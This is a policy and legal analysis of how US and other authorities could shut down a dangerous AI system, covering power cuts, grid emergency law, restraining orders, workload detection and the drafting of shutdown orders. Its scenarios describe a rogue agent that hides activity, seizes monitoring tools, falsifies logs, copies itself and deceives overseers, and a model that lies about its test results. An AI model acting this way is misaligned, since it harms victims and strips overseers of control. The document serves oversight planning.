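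A large training run is in one respect easier to stop than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines work independently, so a miner can spread them among warehouses and garages, but a developer cannot easily rebuild a large training cluster in secret. However, the developer may have a checkpoint that it can copy to another site. If that site is a rented cluster in Malaysia, China's permits don't apply to it, though the American export rule might.

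It would also be hard to know whether an AI cutoff had worked. Anyone could see Bitcoin's computing power falling within days of the orders in June 2021, but no public figure shows how much AI training is taking place in China. If a provincial government reported that it had stopped a dangerous training run, Beijing would have to send inspectors or trust the officials who might have been protecting the run.

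## Cutting electricity to a data center

In June 2021, officials in Sichuan gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines. If the U.S. government decided it had to cut power to a data center running an AI system that had escaped control, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law," according to a white paper that Colgan and colleagues published on October 28, 2026.

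USA TODAY's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* reports that Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, thinks stopping an AI system in a single building "could be trivially easy", for instance by cutting the power. This conflicts less with the view of Colgan and colleagues than it seems to, because Vermeer was talking about the physical act and they were talking mostly about who may order it.

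### Six steps, with the grid last

Colgan and colleagues describe a ladder of six responses. Officials would turn to the grid only after the earlier steps had failed.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
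| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Officials miss one connection, or lack a suitable legal power |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system has computing abroad |

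The fifth step also has legal problems. For example, the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities only during a war or the threat of one.

The early steps can fail because the developer won't or can't act, because the system has taken over the tools for monitoring it, or because people can't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures are not independent, because a capable system could cause several of them by deceiving the people in charge. If they were independent, and each of the first five steps had a one-in-five chance of failing, all five would fail only about once in 3,000 emergencies.

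In the paper's colocation scenario, the rogue agent's victims include utilities and hospital systems. The agent creates new credentials under the verified billing account of the firm running it, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a threat to civilization. They also assumed that the agent runs on identifiable hardware and cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They still consider a power cut "at best a weak backstop", even though these assumptions favor it.

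The paper diagnoses the problem without proposing a solution. It covers only US authority over places where finished models run, and leaves out training sites and cooperation with other governments. Its legal conclusion may be slightly too strong, since some governors have broad emergency powers. California's governor can commandeer private property in a declared state of emergency, and the state lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause. But a governor's lawyers would have to apply that power to a data center for the first time during the emergency itself.

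### The Energy Department's order of October 2026

Grid rules let authorities disconnect large customers when electricity is short. But as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains, the rules were not written for cases where an industrial site might need to be disconnected suddenly because of what it is doing.

The main federal authority is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It applies to emergencies caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The Energy Department can act without notice or a hearing, according to The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*.

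On October 11, 2026, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., applied for an order under this section. PJM expected demand of at least 111,500 megawatts on October 13, with 61,591 megawatts of generation out of service. Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the order the next day, and it ran from October 13 to 16 (Hayek, 2026, *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*).

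The order let PJM run certain power plants and tell customers to use their backup generators, working through the companies that own the power lines. PJM could do this during an Energy Emergency Alert 3, or just before declaring one. At that alert level, a grid operator is cutting off ordinary customers or is about to. In a notice about an earlier order of the same kind, PJM quoted wording that specifically covered data centers and called their generators a "last resort".

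PJM did not have to use this power. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that PJM had asked for similar authority over the winter, in May and twice in July, but by July had never used it. Earlier in July, PJM had told data centers to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes, but they never had to switch. Its alert for October 13 and 14 also required no action from consumers, according to UA.News' *US DOE allows PJM to switch data centers to backup power*.

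A data center that received such an instruction would stop drawing power from the grid, but its chips would keep running on backup generators. Bisnow reported that similar orders in January let data centers run their generators for as long as necessary without the usual limits on emissions and noise. An official who used one of these orders against a dangerous AI system would therefore make it easier for the operator to keep the system running.

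Wright could try a different kind of order, telling a utility to cut off the site and forbidding the operator to use its generators. His lawyers could point to the words "other causes" and argue that the power to regulate the "delivery" of electricity includes stopping it. They would probably lose if a court reviewed the order. The section is about supplying electricity, and in September the D.C. Circuit called it "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" when it struck down an order keeping a Michigan coal plant open. The order would be even further from the section's purpose if the AI system was not affecting the electricity supply.

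The utility might obey even if it doubted that the order was legal. The National Law Review explains that section 202(c) protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with an order, even if a court later sets the order aside. Refusing would be riskier, because the order might turn out to be valid.

Another section of the act, 215A, would fit better if the agent threatened the grid itself. It lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders after the president declares a "grid security emergency", which can include a malicious electronic attack. Because the agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario has broken into utilities, the president might be able to declare one. The section would not help if the agent had attacked only hospitals.

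### Texas and its largest customers

In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which directs regulators to set standards for disconnecting large electricity customers ("large loads") during grid emergencies, according to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*. The law generally applies to customers that need at least 75 megawatts, enough to power about 57,000 H100s in ordinary servers.

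The emergency is again an electricity shortage. When ERCOT, Texas's main grid operator, orders power cuts to keep the grid from collapsing, local utilities must be able to cut off new large customers as well as homes and shops, so the large customers' connections must include the necessary equipment. ERCOT can also require sites with substantial backup generation to use it or reduce their demand.

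In July 2026, the state's utility commission decided the first test case, which involved a data center next to a power plant. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the commission ruled that an emergency cut to the data center's power may exceed the capacity of the paired plant. A site that used 300 megawatts beside a 200-megawatt plant might therefore have to reduce its demand by more than 200 megawatts.

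An official couldn't use Senate Bill 6 against a dangerous AI system when Texas had plenty of electricity. But the law does address how to carry out a decision to stop a system. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals neglect this problem and focus on who should make the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Department of Homeland Security give orders to developers but not to utilities. In Texas, the utility would already have a switch and a procedure. Legislators would only have to add a new reason for using them and lower the law's 75-megawatt threshold, since the colocation site in the scenario probably uses far less.

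Disconnecting several very large sites at once could endanger the power grid. Power plants' output has to match demand from moment to moment, and ERCOT estimates that a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand would put the system at risk of failure, according to WSJ's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). Four campuses with as much computing equipment as the one in Abilene would together use more than that. If an AI system were running at all four, officials would have to warn ERCOT or disconnect the sites one at a time.

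### Why the chips keep running

An official needs the utility to cut power only if the data-center operator won't turn off the machines. Such an operator will presumably let its backup generators run too, and batteries typically keep the chips running for the few minutes the generators need to start.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. The best-documented such event occurred in northern Virginia on July 10, 2024. According to a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, a transmission line fault caused six brief voltage drops in less than 90 seconds. Data centers' protective equipment switched them to backup power without anyone telling them to disconnect, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The Wall Street Journal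 reports that Dominion Energy, the local utility, has since worked with technology companies on keeping data centers connected through brief faults.

Police could cut off the grid connection, block fuel deliveries and wait for the generators to run out of fuel. Many data centers store enough diesel for a day or more. Waiting might eventually stop a training run, but it would give an agent that was breaking into hospital computer systems far too much time. An operator might also decide that a training cluster doesn't need full backup power, because the developer can restart from a checkpoint. A power cut would be much more effective there than at a site that serves users around the clock.

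Data centers are also becoming less dependent on the grid. Troutman (2026) describes projects with their own power plants and no grid connection. A utility could not cut off such a site, so an official would have to go to the plant's owner or gas supplier. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines for new data centers, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*.

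Even ordinary power shortages give companies a reason to prepare for disconnection. The Mississippi utility Entergy warned Amazon that it would have to start disconnecting the company's data centers from the grid at peak times, and Amazon rewired them, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*.

### A restraining order against the operator

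If private companies won't act, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic way to force a shutdown. The fastest court order is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue before hearing both sides. In federal court, the government would have to present sworn evidence that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the operator could respond. The order would last up to 14 days, and the judge could extend it by up to 14 more.

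Federal courts have judges on call, so government lawyers with their evidence ready could probably get an order the same day. Most of the delay would come before and after the court acts. Because the agent falsifies the firm's logs, investigators would have to collect evidence from victims and trace attacks to a building. Then they would have to deliver the order to an operator who might not be answering the phone. Heatmap News reports that the process could give a rogue agent time to copy itself.

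The government also needs a legal claim against the operator, which has only rented out space. A federal statute lets the attorney general seek an injunction against wire fraud, and the agent's bogus consulting fees look like fraud. But fraud requires a person who intends to deceive, and the firm running the agent was deceived too. In 2011, the Justice Department used this statute to get a restraining order against the people behind Coreflood, a network of infected computers. The order let the government send those computers a command to stop running the malicious program. It is a useful precedent for ordering software to stop, but in that case the government could blame human criminals for the fraud.

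A state attorney general might do better with public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets courts order property owners to end a danger to the public, sometimes even one a tenant created. No court appears to have used it to stop an AI system.

Judges have issued restraining orders against data centers for other reasons. In May 2026, a Minnesota county court stopped construction of one on a site of more than 100 acres, according to *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026). That order was easier to give than one shutting down a working data center, because nobody was relying on the building yet.

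If the operator disobeyed, the judge might be able to order the electric utility to disconnect the building. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The Court relied partly on the company's being a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, which is also true of most electric companies. A judge could apply the same reasoning to them, although the building's generators would still start after the power was cut.

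### Other customers in the building

An order to the operator can cover one customer's machines, but the utility may only be able to disconnect the whole building. If the backup generators were off too, every tenant would lose service, perhaps including one of the hospitals the agent had attacked.

Emergency orders for the grid exempt essential services to protect them. The January order for Texas did not require hospitals, 911 call centers or water plants to use their backup generators, according to FOX 4's *Texas winter storm* (2026). An exemption like that is harder to apply to a shared data center, because a hospital's records might be on a few servers in a building that otherwise hosts online shops.

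A judge would have to weigh the harm to these tenants against the harm the agent was doing. The tenants would probably not be in court, and the operator might not be either. Someone who asks for a restraining order normally has to post a bond to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government is exempt. An operator that shut down its building because of a mistaken order might therefore struggle to recover its losses, and its tenants would probably struggle more.

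The judge could reduce the risk by ordering the operator to disconnect the firm's machines first, and to shut down the whole building only if that failed. This would work only if the order identified the firm's machines correctly.

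## Writing an order that identifies the right workloads

A judge who orders a data-center operator to disconnect one customer's machines has to specify which machines those are. The same applies to an Australian minister's direction or an emergency order from the Department of Homeland Security. The order could name a customer, an account, a model, a job, a building or an amount of computing, and each choice would stop different computers.

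Suppose an American developer rents 22,000 H100s in Ohio from a cloud provider. The developer is using 20,000 of them to train a new model, which its engineers have caught lying about its own test results. The other 2,000 run an older, harmless model that reads scans for forty hospitals and forecasts demand for an electric utility. The developer's British subsidiary rents another 1,000 chips in Oregon from a second provider through a reseller and uses them to test early copies of the new model. Both providers store checkpoints. An official with the legal power to give orders to both providers wants to stop all work on the new model and keep the older one running for the hospitals and the utility.

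### Six drafts of one order

In her first draft, she orders both providers to stop serving the developer. The Ohio provider can obey at once, but the hospitals lose their service. The Oregon provider finds no customer of that name, because its customer is the reseller. She could extend the order to the developer's affiliates (companies under the same ownership) and require resellers to pass it on. The Oregon provider would then depend on the reseller's records, and the wider order might also cut off a harmless drug-research company with the same owner.

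She could name the developer's account instead. A provider can suspend a numbered account in minutes, without working out who owns whom. If the developer keeps the hospitals' service in a separate account, that service will keep running. But she has to know every account number, and the reseller might use one account for fifty customers, so suspending it would stop forty-nine others. She should also ask the provider to suspend the account rather than close it, because providers generally delete a closed account's data after a while, and the checkpoints may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

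The official's concern is the model itself, so she might forbid both providers to train or run it. This draft would cover every copy on their machines, but neither provider can see which model a machine is running. Only the developer, or a cloud company that served the model through its own platform, could identify the workloads the order covers. The official would also have to define the model. Training keeps changing the weights, so a description of Monday's checkpoint would not match Tuesday's. If she included every model derived from the same early version, she might also ban the older model the hospitals use.

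Ordering the Ohio provider to end one job would leave the hospitals' 2,000 chips running. But the provider may know only which machines the developer rents, because the developer's own software assigns jobs to them. By the time the order arrives, the training run may be on a different 20,000 chips. The developer could also restart from a checkpoint an hour later and call it a new job, so the order has to cover any job that continues the old one. Small jobs sometimes share a machine, even with another customer's work. If part of the hospitals' service is on the same machines as the training run, someone has to move it before the provider shuts them off. This draft of the order also doesn't cover the copies in Oregon.

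An order to shut down the Ohio building is the easiest to write and check. It would cut off the hospitals' service and every other customer in the building, but it would not stop the tests in Oregon. It might not end the training run either, if the developer were training across linked data centers of the kind the November export rule covers.

Her last draft forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It names no developer, so it could apply to one she has never heard of. The Ohio provider's other large customers would also have to stop once they passed the limit, however safe their models were. The draft would not cover the tests in Oregon, because they are not training runs, and the Ohio run might be months away from the limit.

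### Counting to 10²⁶

Many training runs use 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about half its 8-bit speed, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the Ohio run achieves 40% of that peak, it performs about 7 × 10²³ operations a day:

20,000 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.84 × 10²³

At that rate it takes about 146 days to reach 10²⁶. A run that began on June 1 would cross the threshold on October 25, and until then the developer would not have broken the order.

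To know when the run reached 10²⁶ operations, the provider would need records of how hard the chips were working throughout the whole period. If it relied on billing records alone, it would flag the run almost three months early, because chips working at 100% of peak could have reached 10²⁶ on day 59. If the developer had done the first hundred days elsewhere and brought a checkpoint to Ohio, the Ohio provider's count would start at zero. The order would therefore have to make the developer disclose how many operations had gone into the checkpoint.

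Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total, so that they notice a customer who trains with several providers in turn. An order could limit the rate, and that limit would apply from the first day. But a large inference service can compute at the same rate, so a rate limit alone would also stop popular chatbots.

The order also has to specify how to count operations, because a developer facing a shutdown would argue for the count that gave it the most time. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers and reached the same share of peak, the Ohio run would cross the threshold in 73 days. Heim and colleagues' example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak implies a slower chip, of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, the Ohio run would need about 230 days.

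A lower threshold would take effect sooner. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for halting the largest training runs. They mention 10²⁵ operations as one possible ceiling, which the Ohio run would reach in 15 days. They favor compute thresholds because compute is measurable and a limit can apply before a dangerous ability appears. They accept that developers will learn to build equally capable models with less computing, so they want an expert panel to revise the limit regularly. This approach suits a standing rule, but a threshold adds little in an emergency, when the official already knows which run worries her.

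### What a provider can infer without reading content

The official needs the Ohio provider to find the training run among the developer's 22,000 chips. Heim and colleagues examine what a provider could work out from different kinds of information.

| Information | Examples | What the provider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type of machine, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done |
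| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Which machines are working together, and whether the job looks like training |
| Individual machine | How busy its chips and their memory are | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
| Code and data | Model design, training data | What the customer is building, though the provider normally can't inspect this |

Billing information is the most reliable of these, because a customer can hardly alter it. The traffic between machines is more useful for finding a particular workload. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in regular patterns and stay fairly steadily busy for weeks. Chips that read hospital scans would probably be busier by day than by night and would exchange much more of their data with the outside world. The provider could probably tell the two apart without opening any files. Heim and colleagues interviewed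 six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often already collect this information to improve their services.

They suggest that providers combine these measurements with a declaration from the customer. A developer renting a very large cluster would state what the cluster was for, the provider would check the statement automatically, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. If the Ohio provider had such a declaration, it would know on the night of the order which machines the developer had said it was using for the hospitals.

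The developer might also be able to prove some facts about its work using confidential computing, in which some newer chips run a job in a protected area that even the provider cannot see into. In principle, the developer could show that 2,000 chips were running only the old model, without revealing the model itself. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought nobody had fully tested this kind of proof in commercial use.

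None of this information would have shown the provider that the new model was lying about its tests. Evidence of the danger has to come from the developer's engineers, from victims or from someone with permission to examine the model.

### Tests that tell training from inference

Researchers have tried to identify types of computing automatically from physical measurements. Heim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy across more than 3,000 jobs. They think even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, because a provider could report an innocent customer to a regulator. They also note that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so identifying workloads in a commercial data center might be harder.

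A newer test, described in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), had a lower error rate. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, taking nine built-in readings every second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. These readings don't measurably slow the chip or reveal any code or data. Their program classified 98.2% of the runs correctly as training or something else. It found 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty, so speed would not be an obstacle in an emergency. Users can also adjust the program, so a regulator might accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs, while a provider would probably prefer the opposite. But the largest runs tested used eight chips together, far fewer than the 20,000 in the Ohio run.

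Whoever runs the machines also controls the software that reports these readings. That is acceptable when a cloud provider is checking on a customer, but a regulator checking on a company that owns its chips, such as Google or Meta, would have to trust the company. Saleh K. (2026) points out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips offer few readings an outsider can rely on.

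An inspector could instead measure the electricity a chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen AI models and twenty-five other tasks, including leaving the chip idle. Their program separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. Training was recognizable mainly by the step that updates the model's weights, which inference does not include. However, all the recordings came from a single chip, and an inspector would need access to the building to attach the sensors. That would take too long on the first night unless the sensors were already in place.

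*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead checks a chip against the work its user has declared. Its detector learns from recordings of the declared work and needs no examples of AI training. This could help police an exemption. The developer would declare that its 2,000 exempt chips were only reading scans and forecasting demand, and an inspector would look for signs that they were doing anything else.

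Encryption, dispersed computing and disguise make these judgments less certain. Rahman and Tajdari measured lower accuracy on some unfamiliar disguised workloads, as did Gargiulo and Kulp.

Even with a perfect test of this kind, an official would learn only that a job was training a model, not which model it was or whether it was dangerous. By contrast, Chinese officials looking for Bitcoin mines needed to know only what kind of work the computers were doing.

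### A thousand innocent jobs

False alarms matter much more if the official does not know which customer she is looking for. Suppose a provider is running 100,000 jobs and she wants to stop ten of them. A test that wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 1,000 innocent jobs. Even if it also finds all ten targets, only about one in a hundred flagged jobs will be a target. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the test would flag about 3,060 innocent jobs.

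Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the jobs correctly and miss every target. The figure of 1,000 false alarms applies only if the provider tests each job once. If it tested continuously and acted on any single alarm, it would flag more innocent customers as the night went on.

The provider could reduce false alarms by checking only large jobs, as Heim and colleagues suggest. If fifty of the 100,000 jobs used more than 5,000 chips and all ten targets were among them, a 1% error rate would produce less than one false alarm on average. This works for large training runs, but a finished model can run on a few chips, so the provider would miss copies running as small jobs.

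She should therefore cut off a flagged job only after someone has checked it. If each check takes an engineer half an hour, fifty engineers would need ten hours to check about 1,000 flagged jobs. In a very urgent case, the provider could slow the flagged jobs down while the engineers worked, but it should first exclude any that hospitals or utilities depend on.

### Searching a provider's records

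The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and officials generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) considers how the amendment would apply if the government required cloud providers to report on their customers.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and anyone acting as its agent. A provider that checks its own machines for its own business reasons is not an agent, even if it later reports what it finds. Courts developed this rule largely in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they discover them but doesn't require them to search, so appeals courts have treated the companies' voluntary searches as private. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents, because it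 required them to report only the training runs they knew about. If a new law made providers examine customers' models, which they do not appear to do now, a court might well consider them government agents.

Fourth Amendment protection also depends on the kind of information. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a suspect had dialed. Lu concludes that billing records and usage figures are probably unprotected for the same reason, but that a customer's encrypted data probably is protected, comparing encryption to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is instead more like writing in a foreign language, which gives the writer no right to stop the government from translating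 it. Lu's view fits better with the Supreme Court's more recent decisions on digital privacy.

The latest of these decisions, *Chatrie v. United States*, came after Lu's article. Police investigating a credit union robbery had no suspect, so they got a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the crime. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, even though Google held them and they covered only about two hours. The Court compared them to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. It left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough.

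The ruling concerned records of where people's phones had been, which reveal much more about private life than a count of rented chips does. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the third-party doctrine survives, but courts are applying it to a shrinking share of modern technology. Justice Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could eventually protect a person's Amazon purchase history. A customer's cloud computing bill resembles a purchase history, so a developer now has a somewhat better argument for protecting usage records than it had when Lu wrote. The developer has a much better argument for protecting its checkpoints and training data, which resemble the documents the majority mentioned. WilmerHale adds that a statute already requires a warrant for stored content.

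The official can fairly safely ask the Ohio provider how many chips the developer is using and how busy they are. Asking for a list of everyone who appears to be training a large model is riskier, because she would be starting without a suspect, as the police did in *Chatrie*. Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion, objected that the warrant let the police decide for themselves whose data to request next. They had first wanted more data on all nineteen devices that Google found, and accepted nine only because Google insisted. If the official plans to narrow a list in stages, she should go back to the judge at each stage unless waiting would put lives at risk, since courts allow searches without a warrant in real emergencies.

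If a program flags a job and no employee of the provider reviews it, an official who opens the customer's files may see more than the provider did. Appeals courts disagree about whether the official then needs a warrant. Lu also finds the courts divided on whether a customer who accepts a provider's terms of service has consented to a search.

Switching off machines without examining their contents is not a search, but it might be a seizure, because the developer loses the use of the machines. An appeals court ruled in 2012 that freezing an Oregon charity's assets required a warrant, so an official may also need one to switch off machines.

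The First Amendment limits what the official can demand of the provider. Lu thinks the government can require a company to report plain facts, such as the number of chips in use, but that forcing it to judge whether a model could be used maliciously, or to write software to break its customers' encryption, might be compelled speech. The claims about compelled speech are less settled than the one about facts, but the official can avoid the dispute by asking for figures and letting the government's own experts judge the danger.

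### Describing the forbidden acts

A federal judge who issues an injunction or a temporary restraining order must follow Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The order must state why it was issued, set out its terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail the acts it forbids or requires. It may not describe those acts by referring to the complaint or another document. People who disobey can be fined or jailed for contempt, so the order must make clear what they have to do.

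In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), the Supreme Court reviewed an order forbidding Wisconsin officials to enforce "the present Wisconsin scheme" for committing people to mental hospitals. It sent the case back to the lower court because the officials could not tell exactly which practices they had to stop. An order to stop "operating unsafe AI systems" would be at least as vague. Even an order to stop "training the new model" could fail against the Ohio provider, because it doesn't know which chips are training the model.

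The order itself should therefore list the machines, in a form that the provider's engineers recognize. The list will go out of date if the developer keeps moving its jobs, so the judge could forbid the developer to move them. The judge could also order the provider to stop the listed machines and then report any others that had been exchanging large amounts of data with them in the previous day. The provider could follow those instructions without deciding what counts as training.

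A reseller that received a copy of the injunction and kept supplying chips for the forbidden tests might also be in contempt. But the injunction would not automatically bind every affiliate or future provider, so the official should name the subsidiary, the reseller and the Oregon provider if she knows about them.

Rule 65 governs orders from federal courts, not agencies. But an agency that wants quick compliance has the same practical reason to be specific, because the engineer on duty can't carry out an order she doesn't understand.

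### What the order could contain

The official can use more than one of her six drafts. She can tell the developer to stop working on the model, which only the developer can reliably identify, and give each provider a list of machines. An order for the Ohio and Oregon chips might contain these terms.

| Part of the order | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Target | The training run that began on June 1, any job that continues it, and all copies of the resulting model |
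| Who must obey | The developer, its British subsidiary, the reseller and both providers |
| Machines | Identifiers for the 20,000 chips in Ohio and the 1,000 in Oregon, with the time at which the list was correct |
| Action | Save a checkpoint if this takes less than ten minutes, then stop, all within one hour |
| Evidence | Keep the checkpoints, activity logs and billing records, and let nobody run or copy the checkpoints without permission |
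| Exemption | The 2,000 chips that serve the hospitals and the utility, for that work only |
| Confirmation | A signed report within two hours of stopping, followed by an inspection |
| Expiry | Fourteen days, unless a judge renews the order after reviewing current evidence |
| Restart | The conditions for resuming, and the name of the person who decides |

The duty to keep evidence, which the AI Kill Switch Act also includes, is probably the easiest term to justify, since a wrongly accused developer would want the evidence too. But a saved checkpoint preserves whatever was dangerous about the model, so the providers should keep it where no running job can reach it. If the model might interfere with its own shutdown, the official should skip the ten minutes for saving a new checkpoint and rely on the last one saved.

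An exemption works only if the company that receives the order can tell exempt users from the rest. In June 2026, Anthropic switched two models off for everyone because it could not block only foreign users in real time, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A list of exempt machines avoids that problem as long as the hospitals' service stays on those machines and does not depend on anything the order stops, such as a shared database. The official should check both conditions with the developer and the hospitals before the deadline, because each may know of a connection the other has forgotten.

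A report that the machines have stopped needs checking. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that enforcement without verification "invites covert circumvention". The first check in Ohio could be the building's electricity use, which should fall sharply within minutes if the machines have stopped. In ordinary servers, 20,000 H100s draw about 26 megawatts, and idle chips draw much less. The smaller drop in Oregon might be hard to distinguish from other customers' activity, so an inspector would have to look at the machines.

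A fourteen-day limit on the order would match the usual limit on a federal restraining order. A developer paying for 20,000 idle chips at $2 an hour each loses almost $1 million a day, so an order with no end date would be very hard on a company that turned out to be right. The official can apply for a renewal if the danger remains, but should have to show what investigators have learned since the order was issued.

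The restart terms are the hardest to write. Sobel's rejected British clause left open who would decide whether a data center was fit to reopen. The official could require tests by an independent laboratory before the Ohio run restarts. But Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests of a model's dangerous abilities cannot rule out failures that nobody has thought of, and this model has already lied about its test results. Instead, the official might let the developer resume on 2,000 chips, with an inspector in the building and no access to outside networks, and decide about the other 18,000 later.
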